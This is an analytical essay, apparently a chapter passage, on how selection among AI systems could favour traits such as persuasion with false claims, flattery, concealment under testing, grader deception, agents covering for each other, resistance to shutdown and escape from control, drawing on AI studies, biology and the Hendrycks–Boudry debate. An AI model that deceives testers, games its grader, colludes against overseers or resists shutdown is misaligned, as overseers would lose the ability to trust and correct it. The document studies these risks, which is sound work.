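The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so we can't tell from it how much approval alone contributes to bad behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) isolated the effect of approval using two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A model wrote two messages for each subject, and twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each commented on both and picked one.

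The researchers used two training methods. In the simpler one, they fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments. They then compared each trained model with its original version on new subjects, and used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. Gains are in percentage points above 50 per cent, the result expected if the two models were equally persuasive.

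| Task and model | Gain in audience choices | Share of messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Both became more common in both models. In all, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.

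Llama's social media posts are a large exception, however. They became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience does not always require lying to it. The first row also complicates the pattern, because Qwen's false sales claims increased by 40 per cent in relative terms although the model gained almost no sales. Part of that increase may come from fine-tuning itself. A useful control would be a model trained on randomly chosen messages, because a comparison with an untrained model can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

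The paper's summary makes the results look more dramatic by giving relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's posts, although the large majority of messages contained no detected falsehood before or after training. It also pairs some gains with increases in deception from a different model or training method.

The simulated audience was at least somewhat realistic. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

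El and Zou trained individual models rather than letting a population of them compete, so the changes belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. The experiment shows that persuasiveness and false claims can rise together when training rewards persuasion. It doesn't measure whether more persuasive products tend to make more false claims than their rivals, which would have to be true for customers' choices to have the same effect.

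### Replacing human judgement with automatic scores

These cases suggest changing the selection criterion, most simply by penalising bad behaviour. However, Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalising visible misbehaviour can favour concealment. For example, if 15 of 100 versions cheat openly and 5 cheat covertly, discarding the open cheats reduces the share that cheat from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, but testers will miss all the cheating that remains.

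Harris would use performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than human judgement, to decide which systems reproduce. His aim is to remove the reward for deception that his theorem describes, but he accepts that a system could still win by exploiting a flaw in the test.

The GPT-4o update partly supports him, since user approval helped both to create the flattery and to get the update released. However, automatic tests cover only what their designers thought of measuring, and OpenAI's had also failed to detect anything wrong. The only warning before the launch came from human testers.

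Automatic judges can also have human weaknesses. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the audience was GPT-4o mini, yet false claims still increased in most of the tests. The model had learned from human writing what people find persuasive, so it responded to much the same things people do. Harris's argument therefore applies to a program that checks whether a proof is valid or measures how fast code runs, but much less to a language model that grades essays.

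Even a purely technical score can reward dangerous behaviour. A program, not a person, graded the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and their efforts to deceive it led them to attack a real company. If a developer then copied the agents with the highest recorded scores, more agents would be ready to do the same. Harris distinguishes exploiting a test from deceiving a person. These may well be separate traits in a simple system, but in a more capable one, both could draw on the same skill at working out what an evaluator checks.

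Harris's proposal is most convincing where a program can verify the result and people have tried hard to break the checker. Much of what people want from AI, such as good advice, can't be checked this way, but a developer can combine different kinds of assessment. In the earlier calculation, each extra point of score corresponded to 0.8 points of usefulness. Averaging two such scores raises this to 0.89 if the features that inflate one are unrelated to those that inflate the other, because the variance of appearance falls from 1 to 0.5. Averaging doesn't help if both scores have the same weakness, so an automatic test and a sceptical human expert are a better pair than two automatic tests written by the same team.

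### Scoring groups instead of individuals

A high score can also be misleading when an individual earns it partly at the expense of others. Poultry breeders face this problem when several hens share a cage. A hen may lay more eggs than the rest partly because she pecks them and keeps them from the food. A breeder who breeds from the best layer in each cage could end up with more aggressive birds and fewer eggs.

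Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried a different rule. He put the daughters of each cock in a shared cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did. In the second generation, 68 per cent of the hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8 per cent did, about the same as among unselected hens caged alone. Annual production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed, mainly because the hens lived longer, though they also laid more often. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation.

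Muir's experiment shows that selecting on a group's results can quickly make its members better at living together. It doesn't show how breeding from the best individuals would have turned out, because Muir compared the selected hens with an unselected line.

The equivalent for AI agents would be to score each team on its joint output, then copy or discard the whole team's prompts and memories. In a team of ten, an agent that takes only its share of computing time might finish 10 tasks a day. An agent that takes more than its share might finish 3 more tasks a day but reduce the output of each of the other nine by one task.

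| Team | Tasks per considerate agent | Tasks per grabbing agent | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 considerate | 10 | none in team | 100 |
| 5 considerate, 5 grabbing | 5 | 9 | 70 |
| 10 grabbing | none in team | 4 | 40 |

If a manager copies the agents that finish the most tasks in the mixed team, grabbers will spread and the firm's output will fall as they do. Copying the team that finishes the most tasks in total will spread the considerate agents instead.

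How well selection among teams works depends on who is in each team. If half of all agents are grabbers and the manager forms teams of ten at random, most teams will be mixed, and only a tenth of the variance in grabbing will lie between teams. Selecting among teams will then have little effect on how common grabbing is. If each team consists of copies of one variant, all the variance lies between teams. Muir's families came closer to this than random groups would have, because sisters share many genes. AI developers can achieve it fully because they can fill a team with exact copies.

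Scoring by group gives a team of ten one score instead of ten individual scores. A manager with a fixed number of agents therefore has fewer candidates to choose from, and a few weak agents can survive in a good team.

A more serious risk is that a team may cooperate against the people who score it. Muir could count eggs and dead hens, and the birds couldn't falsify the count by cooperating. AI agents, however, may report their own results or have access to the program that grades them. Group scoring would then favour teams whose members cover for each other, so whoever runs the selection needs a measure of output that the team can't alter.

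## When a population settles on one type and when it stays varied

One variant takes over a population when every copying decision uses the same criterion, that criterion keeps favouring the same variant, copies closely resemble their originals, and the process runs for enough generations. The company whose managers liked confident reports met all four conditions, so one prompt took over among its agents. In a market for AI models, any of these conditions can fail, and chance can change the outcome even when they all hold.

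### Niches

A niche is a part of the environment that favours a different variant from the rest. Suppose half the work in an industry is programming and half is translation. Model A gets 90 per cent of programming tasks and 60 per cent of translations right, while model B gets 65 per cent of programming tasks and 80 per cent of translations right. If programmers and translators buy separately, A will get all the programming and B all the translation, and the market can stay split indefinitely. If every customer wants one model for both jobs, A will take over, because it averages 75 per cent and B averages 72.5. A new model that scored 92 per cent on programming and 85 per cent on translation would take over either way, and developers of general-purpose models are trying to build such a model.

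Variants can also create niches for each other. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski (2017) describes a population of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in which two lineages have lived side by side for over 40,000 generations. One is better at using glucose, the sugar the researchers supply, and the other at using acetate, a waste product the bacteria release. AI models that check other models' code have a similar niche, which grows as more models write code.

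### Frequency dependence

A variant's fitness can also depend on how common it is. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced game theory to biology in 1973 to study such cases. In the hawk-dove game, two agents compete for a prize worth 2, such as some spare computing time. Two sharers (doves) split it and get 1 each. When an exploiter (hawk) meets a sharer, the exploiter gets 2 and the sharer gets 0. Two exploiters fight, and each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 5, an average of −1.5. An agent's fitness is its payoff plus a baseline that is the same for all agents.

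If p is the share of exploiters in the population, the average payoffs are:

exploiter: −1.5p + 2(1 − p)

sharer: 1 − p

| Share of exploiters | Exploiter's average payoff | Sharer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% | −0.45 | 0.30 |

Exploiters spread while they are rare, because they mostly meet sharers, and decline when they are common, because they mostly meet each other. The population settles at 40 per cent exploiters, where both types average a payoff of 0.6. In a population of only sharers, the average would be 1.

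The share of exploiters settles at the prize divided by the damage from losing a fight, as long as the damage is larger than the prize. Doubling the damage to 10 would halve the share to 20 per cent, but no finite amount would eliminate exploiters, since they suffer it only when they fight each other. If the damage fell below 2, exploiters would take over.

The average rate of exploitation in a population can be 40 per cent because 40 per cent of agents always exploit and the rest never do, or because the agents are identical and each exploits 40 per cent of the time. A stable average therefore doesn't show whether a population is varied.

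Being common can also be an advantage. If programmers write tools mainly for the most popular model, its lead will grow. Such populations settle on one type, but the starting shares determine which one, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In other populations, types can replace one another in a cycle. Lenski describes a study of yeast by Paquin and Adams in which a second type displaced the first and a third displaced the second, but the first could beat the third. Fitness could decline over the long term even though selection drove every replacement. AI agents could form a similar cycle if bluffers beat agents that trust them, agents that check every claim beat bluffers, and trusting agents beat checkers because checking takes time.

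### Chance

A favoured variant can disappear while it is still rare. Biologists estimate this risk with a branching model, in which each copy leaves a random number of further copies, independently of the others. In a population of steady size, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage leaves 1.1 copies on average. If the numbers follow the Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent random events, a third of copies leave none at all. The probability x that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out satisfies:

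x = e^(−1.1 × (1 − x))

A single new variant with a 10 per cent advantage survives only about 18 per cent of the time. The survival rate is about 2 per cent with a 1 per cent advantage and about 80 per cent with a twofold advantage.

A variant's chance of survival rises from 18 per cent with one starting copy to 86 per cent with ten. A developer who notices a good variant can almost eliminate the risk of losing it by making a thousand copies at once. But nobody does this for a variant that looks ordinary in tests, so it may disappear before its advantage shows.

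Even if all the variants in a small population are equally fit, random differences in copying will eventually leave only one. Each variant's probability of being the one that remains equals its starting share of the population.

Only a few companies develop leading base models, so one company's decision can outweigh many generations of selection. If models with a certain trait do 20 per cent of an industry's work, and a company whose model does another 40 per cent adds the trait, the share rises to 60 per cent at once. Selection with a 10 per cent advantage would need 19 generations for the same rise, or nearly five years at one generation every three months. The company might make the change for reasons that have little to do with the trait's fitness, such as a lawsuit or a new head of research.

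### Copying errors

Errors in copying can keep a population mixed even when selection always favours one variant. Suppose a firm moves its agents to a new model every month. Agents with an elaborate prompt have a fitness of 2, but at each move the prompt stops working for 30 per cent of the copies. Those copies and all their successors have a fitness of 1. The number of working copies grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7, or 1.4, per generation. Their share of the population stops changing when the population's mean fitness is also 1.4, which happens when 40 per cent of the copies work and 60 per cent are broken.

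A plainer prompt has a lower fitness, 1.5, but only 2 per cent of its copies fail, so its working copies grow by a factor of 1.47 and it displaces the elaborate prompt. This is the simplest form of survival of the flattest. The outcome depends on how often copying fails. If the firm halved both failure rates, the elaborate prompt would grow by a factor of 1.7 and the plainer one by 1.485, so the elaborate prompt would win.

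When the number of possible designs is limited and mutation can lead back to earlier ones, a population settles into a fixed mixture. Harris doesn't expect systems that design their successors to settle this way, because they are very unlikely to return to an earlier design. Even where his theorem on locked copies applies, only fitness has to converge, so designs that differ in many other ways could share the highest fitness and persist together.

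### Moving targets

The selection criterion may change before a variant has time to take over. A twofold advantage takes a variant from 1 to 24 per cent of the population in five generations. If its rival has the same advantage for the next five, the variant falls back to 1 per cent. Such alternation can preserve both variants for a long time.

Competitors often cause the change. A sales agent that wins customers by claiming that stock is running out loses its advantage once customers' own agents learn to ignore the claim. Biologists call the need to keep adapting just to hold one's position the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

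Constantly changing opponents don't always keep a population varied. A variant that copes fairly well with all of them may outlast the specialists, and separate populations could then converge on similar all-round strategies. Experiments that run the same process several times could test whether this happens.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Lenski began the best-known experiment of this kind in 1988, with twelve nearly identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask with limited glucose. The bacteria go through about 6.7 generations between transfers and had passed 66,000 generations by 2017. *Bacterial evolution during human infection*, a later review, puts the count above 75,000.

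Over the first 50,000 generations, a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter than its ancestor, and the fitness of two typical populations differed by only a few per cent. The populations also changed in similar genes. In lineages with a normal mutation rate, more than half of the protein-altering mutations occurred in 2 per cent of the protein-coding genes. But two populations very rarely had the same mutation. Lenski takes this pattern as evidence of selection, because identical mutations should have recurred if certain spots in the DNA had simply been prone to mutate.

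The flasks have always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. None of the other eleven had done so after 66,000, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. The ability depended on a rare rearrangement of DNA and was of little use without certain other mutations. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the descendants of the first citrate users came to dominate their population and then diversified in the new niche.

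Biologists use the term "historical contingency" for this dependence on a population's past. It can exist alongside strong parallel change, and *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports both in bacteria that had run out of food. If AI developers all selected for performance on the same benchmark, their models might likewise reach similar scores while one lineage acquired an ability that the others lacked and that studying them would not reveal.

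The bacteria were also still adapting after tens of thousands of generations in a constant environment. Their improvement slowed, but a curve with no upper limit fitted the measurements better than one that levelled off.

### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested the repeatability of selection among programs whose opponents kept changing. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share one simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and altered existing ones. In each round, the researchers selected for a warrior that did well against the champions of earlier rounds, then added the winner to the list of opponents.

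They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 fixed, human-written opponents. Nearly every human-written warrior lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a typical evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the human-written ones. Selection against a single unchanging opponent had therefore mostly produced specialists.

The researchers ran the process with a growing list of opponents 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior. They described each champion's behaviour by its scores against 317 human warriors. Over the rounds, champions beat or tied more of these warriors, and their behaviour became more alike across runs. The researchers also compared the champions' code by turning each program into a list of numbers, and found that it stayed as varied as before.

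The independent runs came to behave more alike while their code stayed different, much as Lenski's populations became similarly fit through different mutations. But the effect was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. If the trend continued along the fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The runs were also not fully independent, because the same language model wrote all the new code. The model's coding tendencies could have made warriors from different starting points more alike. The lasting variety in the code counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a general comparison of the code may miss a technique the programs share. Runs with the same amount of rewriting but randomly chosen survivors would show how much of the similarity comes from selection.

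Within each round of the experiment, a warrior competed only in its own niche, against others that used a similar amount of memory and a similar number of parallel processes. When the researchers removed these niches, the search found weaker warriors. Cycles of three warriors, in which each beat the next, became 77 per cent rarer when new warriors competed against as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. Testing new entrants against many past opponents can therefore make a population converge instead of cycling.

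### Likeness without selection

Commercial language models already resemble each other in many ways, but selection is only one possible reason. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' text as possible causes, but did not test them.

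These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the likeness comes from answering the same question. But this doesn't explain all of it, because responses to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often as responses with different ideas did.

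Neither team had a comparison with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small one, but suspected that most of the responses they had paid people to write came from language models.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories and compared their answers with older human data where possible. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95 per cent of the time, whereas 31 per cent of people in an earlier study named it first. The models' most common answer was more dominant than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared. The comparison is rough because the people were American students from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

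Convergence also requires models to become more alike over time, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Newer models gave more typical answers than older ones in four of the six main product families that Parikh followed. Some of Anthropic's recent Claude models gave less typical answers than earlier ones, and he found no clear overall trend when he compared models of similar size.

#### Before anyone chooses a winner

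Some of this similarity develops during training, before developers have finished models to choose between. Parikh tested openly published versions of models from successive training stages. One base model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23 per cent of the time, and 54 per cent after its first round of fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, the base models he tested gave the common answer the highest probability of about six leading answers in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

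Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to change such preferences by fine-tuning a base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still gave a river in 48 per cent of its answers and did not pick up the sandwich comparison. When the added example instead matched the model's existing preference for a topic, that preference's share of answers rose to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic. The model did learn the sandwich comparison when the example was repeated five to seven times. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new preference, but it strengthens an existing one far more easily.

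The design of models can make them alike even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that internal activity was more similar across language models with random weights (0.864) than across trained models (0.612). Training made these models less alike internally, but we can't infer from this how similar their answers would be.

#### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes seem to be better evidence of a common origin than shared right answers, which good models should give anyway. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and had more answer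 options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

In the larger set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company or, separately, if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. The researchers suggest that newer models may be converging, but the test questions could also explain some of the agreement. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase agreement, because two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

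*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation arises because the measure subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

### Telling the causes apart

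| Possible cause of likeness | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Answering the same question | People's answers are as alike as the models' |
| Shared architecture | Models of one design are alike even when trained on different data |
| Shared training data | The likeness is present in base models and changes when developers change the data |
| Distillation or other copying | The likeness follows ancestry, includes arbitrary details, and appears only after the copied model's outputs were available |
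| Chance | Separate markets or repeated runs settle on different variants |
| Selection | Among the versions available at one time, those with the trait get more use or more successors, and the trait spreads over several generations |

Arbitrary details are especially useful for telling whether models are alike because of selection or because of a common source. If two models are equally good at flattery but flatter in different words, users may have rewarded both. If they share an odd phrase that serves no purpose, a common source is more likely. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Selection for accuracy is unlikely to produce that much agreement on errors.

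The causes can also work together. A habit may enter many models through shared data and then spread further because users like it. To measure how much selection contributes, researchers would need data on the versions developers rejected as well as those they released. If half the versions in each batch have the habit and developers nearly always release one that does, selection is probably at work, though it may be acting on another trait that tends to occur with the habit.

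Lenski's laboratory regularly freezes samples of its bacteria, so it can revive an ancestor and grow it alongside its descendants to see which does better. AI developers could make similar comparisons more easily, because stored weights don't deteriorate. To test whether a trait spread because users prefer it, they could offer an old model and a new one to similar users at the same price, then offer versions of a single model that differ only in that trait. If users prefer the new model but have no preference between the versions, the trait probably spread for another reason.

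## Which traits would be favoured, with and without human control of copying

When people decide which AI systems to copy, they favour traits that please them or help a system score well on their tests. If systems copied themselves without human control, the traits that spread would be those that help a system obtain computing power, make copies and avoid deletion. The main writers on the subject accept both statements but disagree about whether competition already leads people to copy the systems that would spread without human control, and about whether people can keep control of systems as they make them more intelligent.

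### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks predicts that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whatever their motives. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke does this without intending to harm the ant. Similarly, an AI system that takes over a person's job counts as selfish if this helps the system spread, even if it has no concept of a person.

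This definition is broad enough to include an AI system that sacrificed itself to help its own copies, because the copies carry the same information. It also includes a chatbot that begged users not to switch it off, if the users then kept it running, whether or not it felt anything. Evidence that selection favours selfish systems in this sense is therefore not evidence that they will want power. Hendrycks himself points out that hoarding power or preserving a single copy can reduce a system's fitness.

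His argument starts with competition. Companies and armed forces give AI agents any work that the agents do better or more cheaply than people. At first people check the results carefully, but after months without a serious mistake they drop the checks to save money. They also replace precise instructions with open-ended ones and give the agents access to bank accounts and authority over staff. Organisations that hold back lose to their competitors.

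Agents with weaker constraints do better, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Agents that are hard to switch off stay in use longer, and agents that gain influence achieve more for their owners. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and people lose influence over later generations of AI systems.

| Premise | Type of claim | State of the evidence |
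|---|---|---|
| AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates | Empirical | True of some traits at some levels |
| Competition leads organisations to give agents more authority and check them less | Empirical | Hendrycks offers history and forecasts, but no measurements |
| Agents that deceive, gain influence or resist shutdown spread faster | Empirical | Depends on how often people notice and how they respond |
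| A trait that makes its bearers spread faster becomes more common | Mathematical | Follows if successors inherit the trait and nothing opposes it |
| Developers can't remove such traits by selecting against them | Empirical | Disputed |

An agent that is willing to break the law has an advantage only if breaking it is profitable. Suppose that breaking a rule saves a company $1,000, and that the authorities catch 5 per cent of offenders and fine them $10,000. The average fine per offence is $500, so agents that break the rule do better. If the authorities caught 20 per cent, the average fine would be $2,000, and agents that always obeyed the rule would do better than agents that misjudged the risk and broke it. The premise that weaker constraints give agents an advantage therefore depends on how well people enforce their rules and how well agents can tell when they are likely to be caught.

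Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves and that nobody fully understands, because these perform better. This shows that developers will give up some understanding for better performance, but not that selfish behaviour has spread, which would require measuring the same behaviour in successive generations of systems.

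Hendrycks also predicts what he calls fitness convergence. He argues that if AI systems could rewrite their own values, those that valued only their own spread would displace all those that valued anything else. But a system can spread without valuing its own spread, as the RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes did. Competition would make systems converge on behaviour that spreads them, but systems with quite different values could behave that way.

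He anticipates the objection that people, unlike nature, can choose which systems to keep. In his view, a company that has to keep up with its rivals has little choice, so nearly all industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection. If one company chose less selfish agents, others could still build more selfish ones and overtake it. Once a company depends on an agent, it may be too late to switch to another.

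### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's conditions to show that selection acts on AI, but dog breeding meets those conditions as well as evolution in the wild does. His argument that the result will be selfish depends on what blind selection produces, meaning selection that nobody directs towards a purpose. They think this conclusion follows only if selection among AI systems is blind.

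Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or refusing to breed from them. Competition among these dogs was ruthless, but it favoured the opposite of selfishness because people decided which dogs won. Boudry and Friederich consider it technically correct but misleading to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears, since the breeders' taste already explains the ears.

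Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill while keeping complete control over which ones it copied. But Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to eliminate systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance, which would put those traits at a disadvantage.

They argue that even fierce commercial competition needn't change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

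The comparison with airlines is strongest for failures that customers can see. The public hears about a plane crash and learns which airline was involved, but a customer whose AI agent falsely reports that it has checked a contract may never find out. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has far more uses and its workings are hard to understand, but they respond that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes. They also mention that potato breeders often produced poisonous varieties by accident, which shows that control over reproduction doesn't give breeders control over every trait.

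The distinction between blind and guided selection is more useful when applied to one trait at a time. A developer who keeps the models that program best is selecting deliberately for programming skill and blindly for everything it hasn't tested. Untested traits may spread along with the skill, but there is no general reason to expect them to be selfish. The exception is a trait that leads people to keep a system running. Some users' affection for GPT-4o helped keep it in ChatGPT for six more months, although OpenAI had not chosen the model to inspire affection.

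Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an intelligent system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They agree that a selfish system would try, but object that it would already have to be selfish, which is what the argument is supposed to explain. For selection to produce selfishness, they argue, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

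The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Selection always needs some variation to start with, and a few deceptive systems among many honest ones would be enough. Training could also produce a fully formed deceptive trait, which would then only need to be copied. But Boudry and Friederich are right that in that case the trait would come from training, and selection would explain only why it became common.

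Boudry and Friederich nevertheless agree with Hendrycks that, without human control, AI systems that copied themselves and competed for resources over many generations could be expected to strive for dominance and resist being switched off. A rogue actor could set up such a contest deliberately, or one could start after systems were released by mistake.

They doubt that superintelligent systems would remain subject to blind selection for long, because such systems could plan their own development. But planning doesn't end selection. In Harris's model, programs design their successors, and the lineages that receive more computing power still displace the rest. If several lineages planned for different purposes, those whose plans secured the most resources would come to dominate, whatever their purposes.

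### Selecting for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they think so because breeders selected animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect people's ability to control their reproduction. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could also make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

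The contrast with animals is too neat, because breeders did select for tameness, as the dogs show. But tameness and milk didn't conflict, so breeders could have both. The earlier equation for correlated traits shows what the argument requires:

change in controllability = change carried along by selection for ability + change from direct selection for controllability

The first term was presumably close to zero for cattle, but Müller and colleagues expect it to be negative for AI. People would then gradually lose control unless the second term were positive and large enough to offset the first. They can select directly only for the controllability that their tests detect.

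Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that greater ability brings no desire to escape. Developers have improved chess programs for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than their predecessors. However, a chess program can only choose moves, whereas many current agents can write code and use other computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to deceive the program that graded them. A capable agent can therefore escape its limits while pursuing an ordinary goal, without any drive for dominance.

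Boudry also thinks deception reduces a model's fitness when developers find it, because they retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has driven companies towards better alignment and that models now score higher on alignment tests. The withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update fits this account. But scores would also rise if models had become better at recognising and passing the tests, so higher scores alone don't show that alignment has improved.

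Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that testers can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. A model that fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without such a failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail disastrously in about 100 of them. Cattle breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, but a single cow could do only limited harm.

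#### Many breeders with different aims

In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors also argue that domestication requires central control, which AI developers often don't have. A company may select for docility before releasing a model, but a social media platform that adapts the model may select for versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may select for versions that evade filters. Later rounds of selection could therefore bring back traits the company removed.

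Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people with their own aims choose the traits. Thousands of independent breeders likewise produced the many kinds of medieval crops and dogs. He adds that having a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type.

His point about variety holds for traits that only some breeders want. But if a trait benefits nearly every breeder, they can all select for it independently. A salesman, a political campaigner and a fraudster want different things from an AI system, yet all three would prefer a persuasive one. Their systems could become equally persuasive and still differ in other ways.

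Whether to call this breeding or natural selection makes little difference to which traits spread, but it affects the remedy. Laws and penalties can change people's choices if they are choosing harmful traits, but if systems are spreading without anyone choosing them, somebody has to find and stop the systems.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Selection can defeat a test even among programs too simple to intend anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes an experiment by Ofria with small self-copying programs, known as digital organisms. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the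 system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

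He then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Similarly, an AI agent that cheated at random in one task out of 20 would have a 60 per cent chance of completing ten test tasks without cheating, and a 0.6 per cent chance of completing 100.

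Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring the organisms in the environment where they lived instead of relying on a separate test. He tracked copying rates along each lineage and removed any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The experiment weakens the charge that Hendrycks's argument is circular, because the organisms had no selfish motives to hide, yet selection acting on random mutations still produced concealment. It only partly answers the domestication argument, because Ofria's organisms copied themselves and he only removed some of them, so fast copying was an advantage everywhere except in the test. In a fully domesticated population, a system gains nothing by hiding a trait during testing unless the people who later decide whether to copy it reward that trait.

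Developers and customers sometimes favour different traits in commercial AI systems. Suppose a developer rejects models that flatter its testers, but customers prefer models that flatter them. A model that flatters only customers will pass the test and then be used more. Concealment can therefore spread under human-controlled copying when testers penalise a trait that users reward. Hendrycks cites a similar but deliberate case, in which Volkswagen's engineers used software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests.

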